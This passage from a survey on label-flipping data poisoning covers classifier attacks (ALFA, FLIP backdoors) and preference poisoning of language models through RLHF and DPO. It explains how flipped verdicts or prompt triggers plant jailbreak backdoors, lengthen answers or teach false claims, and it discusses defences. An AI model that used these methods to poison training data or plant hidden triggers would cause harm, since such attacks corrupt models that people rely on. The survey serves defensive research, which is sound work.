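Their own method, ALFA, looks for labels on which the honest classifier would have a high error but a classifier trained on them would have a low one. If such a classifier exists, training on those labels will tend to produce it. ALFA alternates between two easier problems. It trains a classifier on the current mixture of honest and flipped labels, then adjusts the mixture to suit that classifier, allowing each label to be partly flipped. The mixture settles after five to ten rounds, and the attacker then flips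 the labels with the largest flipped fractions until the budget runs out. This took about three seconds for 300 training examples.

Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler strategies on ten real datasets. The first flips labels at random. The second starts with the examples nearest the decision boundary, which imitates a careless labeller who gets the hard cases wrong. The third starts with the examples furthest from the boundary, which imitates a malicious labeller who gets the easy cases wrong. The researchers trained on 200 examples, half from each class, and repeated each run 60 times. They measured what share of the labels each strategy had to flip before the classifier was wrong half the time. The averages over the ten datasets follow.

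| Classifier | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary (RBF kernel) | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

For the linear classifier, ALFA's optimisation does barely better than flipping the furthest examples first, and on four of the ten datasets it does slightly worse. It helps against the curved boundary, which a single label can bend more. On one dataset, ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of the labels, or between four and five out of 200.

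These results make the choice of labels harder for an attacker inside a crowd, because the easiest labels to change are those on which honest workers already disagree. If people and models find the same items hard, those labels lie near the boundary, where flips do the least harm. To flip an obvious case, the attacker has to outvote workers who nearly all agree. The flipped label also stands out from those of similar examples, and a defender who relabels points by their nearest neighbours relies on that mismatch.

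Random flips do little damage because they largely cancel out. If an attacker flips 20% of the labels at random in a large version of the email example, the average label of a typical spam email falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and that of a typical ham email rises from −1 to −0.6. Both w and b then shrink on average to 60% of their values without the attack, which leaves the boundary, −b/w, where it was except for chance variation in which labels are flipped. The effect of that variation shrinks as the dataset grows.

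The damage to real models is somewhat greater than this because they can fit some of the individual wrong labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped labels at random in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They trained each model on 8,000 images and tested it on 2,000.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, honest labels | 5% flipped | 20% flipped |
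|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 83.00% |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 79.05% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 84.35% |

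With 5% of the MNIST labels flipped, logistic regression lost 2.4 points of accuracy and the random forest lost 0.55. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, here 100, and a scattered wrong label probably affects only a small part of some of them. The two linear models have one weight per pixel for each of the ten classes, or 7,840 weights for 8,000 images, which lets them fit wrong labels. The experiment used one fixed random seed, so the smallest differences are unreliable. The forest's 0.55-point loss amounts to 11 test images, and on Fashion-MNIST the forest did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%.

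Flips chosen by an attacker do much more damage than random ones. Paudice and colleagues tested their greedy search on a linear classifier with three tasks: diagnosing breast cancer, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, and recognising spam. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. Flipping 20% at random raised the error of Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression on MNIST from 9.95% to 17%, a factor of 1.7.

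The two experiments differ in more than the choice of flips. Paudice and colleagues trained on only 100 examples, so 20% meant 20 labels, and averaged their results over ten random splits of each dataset. Their attacker also knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, an assumption they call unrealistic and intend as a worst case. Khan and Abusaqer trained on 80 times as much data, and their model had to distinguish ten digits. A sixfold increase in error can also start from a low error rate. For example, a classifier that misclassified 2% of digits before the attack would misclassify 12% after it.

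### Why accuracy can hide the harm

An attacker can sometimes succeed without an optimisation method. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. To poison the data, Dahme picked 48 truck recordings at random and relabelled them as cars. The poisoned network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

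Dahme gives the poisoned share as 0.5%, which is 48 of the 9,600 recordings. But only about 260 of the 9,600 were trucks, and about 182 of those trucks were in the training set, so the attacker relabelled about 26% of the training trucks. The same 48 flips among the roughly 8,100 car recordings would have affected fewer than 1% of them.

The rarity of trucks also makes overall accuracy a poor way to detect an attack on them. Out of 1,000 recordings, about 27 are trucks and 844 are cars. If a model went from recognising every truck to recognising none, its accuracy would fall by only 2.7 percentage points, and a model that answered "car" to everything would still score 84.4%. Checking the results for trucks separately would reveal the failure at once. In general, if a class makes up a share β of the test data, a complete failure on that class lowers accuracy by at most β. Dahme says this limit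 holds for any model and any method of attack, but it covers only errors on the targeted class. Flips can also cause errors on other classes, which would lower accuracy further.

This experiment's results may not be reliable. If the clean network had recognised all the trucks, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy didn't change. Either the clean network was already poor at recognising trucks, or the poisoned one offset the loss by classifying more cars correctly. Dahme reports that the clean network mistook almost no trucks for cars, but not how many trucks it identified correctly. It is also surprising that the poisoned network would misclassify almost every truck when 74% of the trucks in the training set were still labelled correctly. The largest attack reportedly relabelled 192 trucks, which is more than the training set contained.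 The arithmetic about rare classes still holds, but the 95.7% figure needs to be replicated on a larger model with more trucks.

Dahme also stamped a small white square on the network's input, an image of the sound, hoping the square would trigger the wrong answer. The network mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars with or without the square, because the flipped labels had already caused this error.

### Planting a trigger without touching the data

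A backdoor leaves the model accurate until a trigger appears. Attackers usually plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and giving those images the wrong label, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. An attacker who can change only labels seems unable to plant a backdoor, since the model never sees the trigger during training.

Jha and colleagues showed otherwise with an attack called FLIP. Suppose the attacker wants trucks that carry a certain pattern to pass as deer. FLIP proceeds in three steps:

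1. **Make the model the attacker would like the victim to have.** The attacker privately trains an "expert" in the usual way, on truck pictures that carry the pattern and the label "deer". During training the attacker saves the model's weights at many points, along with the batch of pictures it used at each one.
2. **Find labels that push an honest model the same way.** From a saved point, the attacker computes two training steps. One uses the expert's batch. The other uses the same pictures without the pattern, but with labels the attacker can adjust, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker changes these labels to bring the two resulting sets of weights closer together, and repeats this from many saved points.
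3. **Turn the result into ordinary labels.** Each picture gets a score, which is higher the more strongly the adjusted labels favour some wrong class over the right one. The attacker flips the labels of the m pictures with the highest scores.

The attack works because training on pictures with the pattern affects the model only by changing its weights. If flipped labels on clean pictures change the weights in nearly the same way, the model responds to the pattern.

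Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The table shows how often the model assigned images containing the trigger to the attacker's class, averaged over ten runs.

| Data and model | Trigger | 300 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | faint waves over the whole picture | 54.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
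| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | small patch in each corner | 95.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | three altered pixels | 6.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | waves | 32.2% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | waves | 9.2% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | waves | 24.7% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | waves | 31.6% | 56.0% | 57.0% |

In the first row, the 1,000 flips are 2% of the labels, and they lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures only from 92.4% to 90.7%. Simpler attacks, such as relabelling random trucks as deer, needed about ten times as many flips. The success rate varies a lot with the trigger and the model.

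In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a study mainly about auditing labels for such attacks, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated two of these experiments with 1,500 flips. The wave trigger worked 99.7% of the time, almost exactly as published. The corner patch worked only 32.4% of the time in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%. The triggers may have differed, because Dey and Islam's patch altered nine pixels, the size of one 3 × 3 patch, whereas Jha and colleagues had put a patch of that size in every corner.

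Dey and Islam also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 labels flipped in the attack on trucks were on pictures of trucks, although FLIP's scoring does not require this. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so flipping 3% of the dataset's labels relabelled about 26% of the class, the same share as in Dahme's experiment. The model must still have classified most trucks without the pattern correctly, because overall accuracy fell by only about three points, and misclassifying the whole class would have lowered it by about nine.

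To get 1,000 chosen labels through a crowd that casts five votes per picture, an attacker would need three malicious votes on each target, or 3,000 of the 250,000 votes (1.2%). This assumes that the platform lets the malicious accounts choose their pictures. The attacker would also need most of the pictures in advance to compute the flips, and FLIP is more sensitive to missing pictures than to a wrong guess about the victim's model. Labels computed for a ResNet-32 still worked 98% of the time on a ResNet-18 with 1,500 flips, but they worked 40% of the time on a large pretrained vision model of which the victim retrained only the last layer.

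Someone who supplies the teacher model in knowledge distillation can control the labels more finely, because the student learns from the percentages the teacher assigns to each class rather than from a single class. Jha and colleagues' variant softFLIP passed a backdoor on to the student by designing these percentages. Researchers had considered distillation a defence against backdoors, and Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoored teacher responded to its trigger 99.9% of the time, while its student did so only 0.2% of the time.

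### How close flips come to stronger attacks

An attacker who can change only labels has to work with inputs that other people selected. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows how much an attacker can gain by designing the inputs as well. Adding 3% poisoned emails raised the error of a linear spam filter from 3% to 24%, even though a defense removed suspicious-looking examples before training.

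In distributed training, an attacker may have even more freedom. Many computers each calculate a gradient, a list of numbers specifying how to change each weight in the model, and a central server combines these gradients. An attacker who controls one of the computers can send any numbers in place of its gradient. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how much of the damage possible with arbitrary gradients an attacker could do by flipping labels alone.

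In each round, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker compares the gradient that honest labels would give with the one the server will receive, and flips labels to make the two agree as little as possible. This is much easier than solving the two-level problem for the whole of training. For logistic regression with averaged gradients, each flip changes the agreement by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips. The attacker can therefore score every possible flip and take the highest-scoring ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice does better in that round, though another might do better over many rounds.

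On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally did more damage than the same number of random ones. The researchers also tested two rules that servers use to resist malicious computers. One takes the median of each number in the gradients across computers, and the other takes the average after discarding the highest and lowest 10%. Against a small neural network trained under either rule, the flips did nearly as much damage as a gradient attack called "A Little Is Enough". The flipped labels belong to real, unaltered pictures, so the gradients they produce aren't extreme enough for the rules to exclude.

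El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also distinguish the share of the data an attacker can reach from the share of those labels the attacker flips. An attacker can change 5% of all labels by flipping every label in 5% of the data or a quarter of the labels in 20% of it. The second approach generally does more harm, because the larger pool contains more of the labels that do the most damage when flipped. For crowdsourced data, this suggests that many accounts with a few wrong answers each are worse than a few accounts that are always wrong, and are also harder to spot.

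The attacker in these experiments sees the model in every round and picks new flips each time. A crowd worker labels a picture once and never sees the model, so the setting fits a compromised participant in shared training much better than a crowd worker.

### What decides the damage

The share of the targeted class that is poisoned indicates the harm better than the share of the whole dataset. A large share of random flips may barely affect a random forest, while a much smaller share can severely damage a model's performance on one class if the attacker concentrates the flips there. For rare classes, the poisoned share of the class can be dozens of times larger than the overall share. The type of model matters too. Xiao and colleagues needed fewer than half as many chosen flips to defeat the more flexible classifier as to defeat the linear one. But flexibility alone doesn't explain vulnerability,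 since a random forest can also draw complicated boundaries and withstood random flips best. None of these experiments tested chosen flips on a random forest.

More training data helps the defender, but how much depends on the classifier. Xiao and colleagues repeated their tests with 100, 200 and 300 training examples. Against the linear classifier, ALFA needed to flip about 30% of 100 labels and 26% of 300, so the number of flips rose almost in proportion to the data. Against the classifier with a curved boundary, it needed to flip 8% of 100 labels and 12.6% of 300, or about 8 and 38 labels, so tripling the data meant nearly five times as many flips.

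An attacker who wants to raise errors in general must therefore flip more labels as the dataset grows. Paudice and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in their experiment, which came to 20 labels, but the same share of CIFAR-10 would be 10,000. FLIP planted a working backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 flipped labels. An attacker who wants to ruin one rare class needs only enough flips for that class, however large the rest of the dataset is.

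## Can annotators steer a language model by flipping preferences?

Chatbot developers train models on many thousands of preference labels. To produce one, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers from a language model, then says which answer is better. There is often no agreed right choice. In experiments on small open models, attackers who changed only these labels made a model write longer answers and made a scoring model favour answers of their choice. They needed far more flips to make a model harmful in general, unless they could also write part of the prompts.

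### How a verdict trains a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z:

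P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose y scores 2 and z scores 1. The formula gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 that the annotator prefers y. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, by minimising a loss equal to the negative logarithm of each verdict's probability. If the annotator chose y, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If an attacker flips the verdict, the loss rises to −log 0.27 = 1.31.

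Training lowers the loss by changing the gap between the two scores. The honest verdict pushes the gap up with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and the flipped verdict pushes it down with a strength of 0.73, so the flip changes the push by 1. This change is the same for every pair. For example, if the gap were already 3, the honest push would be 0.05 upwards and the flipped one 0.95 downwards.

Flips can matter even when the attacker is outvoted. Suppose ten people judge the same pair of responses, eight choose y, and the developer trains on all ten judgments. If nothing else constrains them, the two responses' scores end up log(8/2) = 1.39 apart. If two of the votes for y are flipped, y still wins a majority vote six to four, but the gap falls to log(6/4) = 0.41.

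Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same verdicts without a separate reward model. It computes an answer's score from the language model, as β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β controls how far the model may drift from the starting model. If training has doubled the probability of y and halved that of z, and β is 0.1, the gap between their scores is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14. Training on a flipped verdict makes the worse answer more probable relative to the better one.

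False preference labels are hard to catch because an odd choice may reflect an unusual taste. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even manual screening can't reliably identify them.

### The cheapest set of flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) work out how few preference labels a dishonest annotator would have to falsify to steer a language model. They assume the attacker sees the whole labelled dataset but can't alter any prompt or answer.

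Their reward model describes each answer by n numbers, called features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. For pair i, let v_i be the list of differences between the two answers' features, and let θ_i be the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. With N pairs, the weights that training finds depend on the verdicts only through the sum

θ_1 v_1 + θ_2 v_2 + … + θ_N v_N.

This sum contains only n numbers, however many pairs there are. Any two sets of verdicts with the same sum train the same reward model, so the attacker can choose the set that is easier to produce.

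For example, suppose the only feature is length, and honest annotators prefer the shorter answer in each of four pairs. The longer answer has 10 extra words in three of the pairs and 30 in the fourth. Flipping the first three preferences adds 30 to the sum, and so does flipping only the fourth. Either way, the reward model gives length no weight, but the second method needs only one flip.

With n features, the attacker has to match n sums at once but can flip any of N verdicts. If N is much larger than n, many combinations of flips have the same effect. If n is larger than N, there is usually only one, so the attacker can't get the same effect with fewer flips.

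Kusaka and colleagues start from the verdicts that some existing attack would produce, θ_A, and the honest ones, θ_O. They then look for the smallest change ζ with the same effect:

minimise |ζ_1| + … + |ζ_N|, subject to Σ ζ_i v_i = Σ (θ_A,i − θ_O,i) v_i and 0 ≤ θ_O,i + ζ_i ≤ 1 for every i.

This is a convex optimisation problem because it allows fractional flips, so a standard solver finds the best answer without the guesswork that label flips against ordinary classifiers require. The attacker then rounds the fractional flips to whole verdicts.

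The researchers applied this to an attack from *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) designed to make a model's answers longer. The original attack flipped 5% of the verdicts. The table shows how many flips the optimisation saved, and how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained by DPO on honest verdicts.

| Dataset | Model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, fewer flips |
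|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the features outnumbered the training pairs and the method saved nothing.

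The optimised attack was sometimes less effective, though. In the last row, flips fell from about 8,000 to 5,600, but the extra length also halved. Some of that reduction may therefore be no better than running the original attack with fewer flips. A fair test would compare the optimised and original attacks with 3.5% of verdicts flipped in each.

Several idealisations could explain the gap between theory and experiment. In the theory, the attacker can set the probability of each verdict, whereas a real annotator can only say yes or no. The theory also assumes that the developer's training finds the exact optimum, that the attacker knows the features and that the features stay fixed. In the experiments, DPO retrained the whole model, which changes its features. Kusaka and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an attack on a model with adaptable features could require far fewer flips, because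 the attacker might have to match only one sum instead of n. They consider this case too pessimistic for real training.

### Steering towards a chosen model, and a defence

An attacker may aim for a complete target model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO on a simplified model that chooses between answers using a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, flipping pair i always changes the gradient, the total push on the weights, by β v_i. This is the constant change of 1 from the earlier example, multiplied by β and the feature differences.

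The attacker first calculates g, the gradient of the honest data at the target weights, which would normally move the model away from the target. The attacker then looks for a few flips that together change the gradient by −g, so that it is zero at the target and training settles there. If every answer's feature vector has norm at most 1, each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖ / (2β) flips. A developer could use such limits to rule out some attacks.

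Finding the best flips is hard in general, so the researchers propose a greedy method called BMP-A. It picks the pair whose vector lines up best with the remaining target, subtracts that vector and repeats. On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, it found all seven flips of a planted attack in about a seventh of a millisecond. The test was favourable because the researchers had built the target from those seven flips, so it was certain to be reachable. An attacker's preferred target might not be reachable by any set of flips.

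Yang, Xu and Lai later proposed two defences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). Both use the length of β v_i to measure how much harm a flip could do. This length doesn't depend on which answer won, so the developer can calculate it correctly even from poisoned data. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the largest values, while Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither method identifies which verdicts are false.

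They tested both on 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford dataset, with 30% of the verdicts flipped, and measured how far each resulting model was from one trained by DPO on honest verdicts. A distance of 0 means the two models behave identically on the test answers.

| Attack | Training method | Distance from the honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the pairs with the largest possible effect | DPO | 0.155 |
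| Same | Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 |
| Same | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| BMP-A | DPO with a penalty for leaving the starting point | 0.1296 |
| BMP-A | Soft-Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.1232 |
| BMP-A | Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.1176 |

Trim-K got its best result against an attack that suited it almost ideally, because the attacker flipped the 48,000 pairs with the largest possible effect and the defence deleted the same number by the same criterion. Against BMP-A, which also chooses flips for their direction, trimming reduced the distance by only 9.3%.

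The developer must also set an upper limit, K, on the number of flips. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and the defence throws away honest data if K is too high. On three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the verdicts. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack, and most of the attacks on language models described below used 5% of the data or less. The main experiments trained a simple model on 384 fixed features, so they do not show how well trimming would protect a full language model.

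### What the attacks did to language models

Experiments on language models differ in what the attacker can change. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks that only flip preferences with attacks that also add a trigger phrase to the prompts. It builds on *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), in which a secret trigger at the end of a prompt makes the model give harmful answers on any topic. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary users who write prompts and rate the answers.

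| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | verdicts only | 0.3% | reward model favoured the attacker's chosen answers nearly every time |
| Wang and colleagues | verdicts only | 5% | longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | verdicts only | 25% | as harmful as after flipping 50% at random |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | verdicts and a trigger in the prompts | 0.5% | harmful answers when the trigger was present |
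| Rando and Tramèr | verdicts and a trigger in the prompts | roughly 3–5% | harmful answers when the trigger was present |
| Hillel and colleagues | prompts and ratings | 10% | false claim chosen in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5% |

Wang and colleagues wanted longer answers without an obvious loss of safety, since customers often pay by length. They took pairs in which the annotator had preferred the shorter answer, kept those whose two answers got nearly equal scores from a reward model trained on unflipped labels, and flipped the pairs with the largest difference in length. The average answer of a LLaMA-7B model grew from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments), and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. When the researchers skipped the score check, answers reached 116 tokens, but 16.7% of them were harmful.

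An attacker who wants a hidden side effect is therefore better off flipping close calls, although flipping clear cases is often a better way to ruin a classifier. Flipped close calls are also harder to spot, because honest annotators disagree about them. The reward model trained on honest labels matched only 69.9% of the safety verdicts in the test data, and the attack lowered this to 69.0%. A developer who watched only that figure would probably not notice the attack.

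A simple defence worked poorly, partly because the flipped pairs were close calls. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, hoping to catch the flips. But if two scores differ by only 0.1, a flip raises the loss from 0.64 to 0.74, while an honest annotator who prefers an answer scored 2 points lower produces a loss of 2.13. The filter is therefore likely to remove many honest labels before it reaches the flipped ones. After filtering, the poisoned model still gave longer answers to 65% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12%.

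The attack can also create a trigger without changing any text. Wang and colleagues flipped preference labels only on questions containing the word "How". The model then gave longer answers to 70% of the test questions with that word and 54% of those without it.

Wu and colleagues needed a much smaller share because they had a narrower goal, which was to make the reward model score a chosen set of answers above others. One of their methods flips the pairs that most resemble those answers. The 0.3% figure comes from a safety task with LLaMA-7B. In robot control, video games and product recommendation, success varied, and many attacks needed 1% to 10%. The success rate measures the reward model's scores rather than a chatbot's behaviour, although they also found a significant effect on language models trained with the poisoned scores.

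Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a language model give harmful answers on any topic. They trained a model on honest data and then flipped the verdicts on which it was most confident. The table compares this with flipping half of all verdicts at random, which leaves the verdicts with no information about which answers are harmless. An attacker who flips a well-chosen 25% seems to cancel the safety training to about the same degree, but canceling safety training is far short of finely controlling what the model says.

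With a trigger, the attack needed far less poisoned data, since the model could learn to associate one fixed phrase with harmful answers. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or about 212 of 42,537 pairs, GPT-4 rated a Llama 2 model's answers at 3.42 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Random selection needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43. However, the 0.5% result came after five passes through the data, and the rating was only 2.09 after two. An ordinary annotator also can't add a phrase to prompts that the company supplies.

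*Best-of-Venom* (2024) considers an attacker who injects complete preference pairs. It reports that detection methods were ineffective, but that training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack.

### Thumbs up from ordinary users

Chatbot users can write prompts and rate the answers, and Hillel and colleagues showed how a user can also more or less dictate the answer. In one example, the user asks the chatbot to flip a coin. On heads it should reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that no such species exists. The user then gives a thumbs up if the reply is false and a thumbs down if it is true.

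The coin flip matters because the user can reward the false reply only if the model sometimes produces it, and the reward would have little effect if the model always did. In a test of the method, GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time.

The researchers then simulated a log of 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, and used it to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They mostly used KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. When the malicious prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?", the model chose the false description in 65% of multiple-choice tests. For a false financial headline, this rate rose from 34% to 81%.

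Open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use, gave weaker results. At the same volume of poisoned data, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to teach, and 60% of the model's programs skipped a security check after only 200 malicious ratings. The model could presumably write such code already, so training only had to make it more likely to do so.

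Hillel and colleagues call the results under DPO comparable, but they report only 11% for multiple-choice tests and 5% for open-ended questions. The strongest results may therefore depend on the training method.

### From open models to commercial training

None of these experiments attacked a commercial developer's training process. The language models they attacked had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Larger models may not be much safer, since *PoisonBench* (Fu, 2025) found that they were not always more resistant to poisoned preferences.

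An annotator's limited view of the data is probably a more serious limit. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker the entire dataset, while a hired annotator normally sees only the pairs assigned to them. Choosing which pairs to flip may also require access to the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. An attacker who used an open model to select pairs could therefore choose mostly the wrong ones for a commercial model.

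Commercial vendors also screen their annotators, which makes it harder to place many dishonest ones. But screening questions tend to have clear answers, so they may miss someone who lies only when two responses are close in quality. On a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, a 5% attack needs about 8,000 false labels, or 200 from each of 40 accounts. A well-organised group could plausibly manage that if nobody checks the work.

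Developers now get much of their feedback from other models, so human annotators have fewer preferences to flip. If models supplied 90% of the preferences in the same dataset, an attacker would have to flip half of the human ones to reach 5% of the total. An attacker might have more success writing answers that mislead the model judging them.

This calculation assumes that the poisoned share matters more than the number of poisoned examples, and researchers disagree about that. According to Yang and colleagues, the theoretical results in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) imply that an attacker who injects new pairs must add a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In their financial news test, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000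 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate.

The ordinary ratings in that test came from a general-purpose dataset and probably had little to do with the false headline, so they were unlikely to counteract it. A commercial developer might have many honest ratings on popular subjects, but few or none on an obscure product or a newly invented animal. Hillel and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't test any of commercial developers' private safeguards, such as filters that discard suspicious ratings before training.

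## How can an attacker who assigns no labels know which labels will be given?

An attacker can predict what label an honest and competent labeller will give, because the right label follows from the content of the example. A spammer who sends an advertisement for cheap watches knows that the recipient will mark it as spam, if the recipient marks it at all. By choosing the content, the spammer in effect chooses the label. More careful labelling doesn't help against this attacker, because a careful labeller is more likely than a careless one to give the label the attacker expects.

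### The contamination assumption

The 2008 attack on SpamBayes relied on this kind of prediction. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can send emails that the victim will later use for training, which they call the contamination assumption. They added two restrictions. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose its headers, the technical lines that record where it came from. The victim always trains on attack emails as spam.

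They describe three ways for such emails to get into the training set:

- A victim who periodically retrains on all mail will train on anything the attacker sends.
- A victim who labels a training set by hand will label the attack emails as spam "because they genuinely are spam".
- A victim who retrains only on the filter's mistakes will train on the attack emails that the filter gets wrong. The attacker then has to write emails that do their damage and also fool the current filter.

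Only hand labelling explains where the label comes from. Retraining on all mail puts the email in the training set, but someone or something still has to label it. If the filter is retrained on its mistakes, the attacker must also predict that it will misclassify the email as ham, so that the user corrects it. An email full of everyday words has a fair chance of passing the first time. After training on a few such emails, though, the filter will probably start to catch them, and it won't be retrained on the ones it catches.

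Nelson and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't depend on the spam label. Attack emails trained as ham could be more powerful, because they could help later spam reach the inbox. But the spam label is much easier to predict, because anyone can write an email that a stranger will call spam, whereas the recipient has to accept an email as legitimate to label it ham. Nelson and colleagues also chose not to consider users who inspect the training data and remove attack emails.

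### How sure the attacker needs to be

The attacker can afford some wrong predictions. Let q be the chance that an injected point gets the expected label, G the attacker's gain if it does, and L the loss if it does not. On average the attacker gains qG − (1 − q)L, which is positive when

q > L / (G + L).

This expected-value calculation helps show when a guess is good enough, though it is not a published theorem about poisoning. If L is three times G, q must exceed 0.75.

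The loss depends on what the attacker wants. The earlier email, "cheap watches, invoice attached, meeting", raises the score of "invoice" from 0 to 0.27 if the recipient marks it as spam. If the recipient leaves it as ham, the only harm to an attacker who wants to block invoices is that a second such email, if marked as spam, would raise the score to 0.25 instead of 0.27. This loss is about a twelfth of the gain, so the email is worth sending if q is above 1/13, or about 8%.

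A spammer who wants the filter to accept the name of a new product takes a bigger risk. The name gets a raw score of 0 if the first message counts as ham and 1 if it counts as spam. The gain and the loss are about equal, so q must exceed one half for the attempt to be worthwhile. It must be higher if a wrong guess also gets the sender's address blocked.

### What a prediction can rest on

An attacker can predict a label most reliably from the true class of the content. Newsome, Karp and Song studied systems that learn to recognise computer worms from samples of network traffic in *Paragraph* (2006). One way to label the traffic is to run the vulnerable program under close monitoring and see whether the traffic takes control of it. This test is very reliable, so it stops attackers who want the system to mistake harmless traffic for a worm. But a worm author who sends a real worm can be nearly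 certain that the test will label it correctly.

Simpler labelling methods are predictable because they rely on rules of thumb. Newsome and colleagues mention a rule that flags any computer that opens too many connections. An attacker could open many connections and then send harmless traffic, which the rule would label as a worm. Another rule flags only computers that have scanned for open ports, so it would miss a worm that uses a prepared list of targets instead of scanning. These attacks depend on the labeller's mistakes, so they are clean-label only in NIST's broader sense.

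Polygraph, one of the systems that Newsome and colleagues attacked, used old network traffic as its examples of innocent traffic, on the grounds that a new worm could not appear in it. A patient attacker could exploit this by sending harmless requests that contain chosen strings of bytes, even before finding a vulnerability, and putting the same strings in a worm later.

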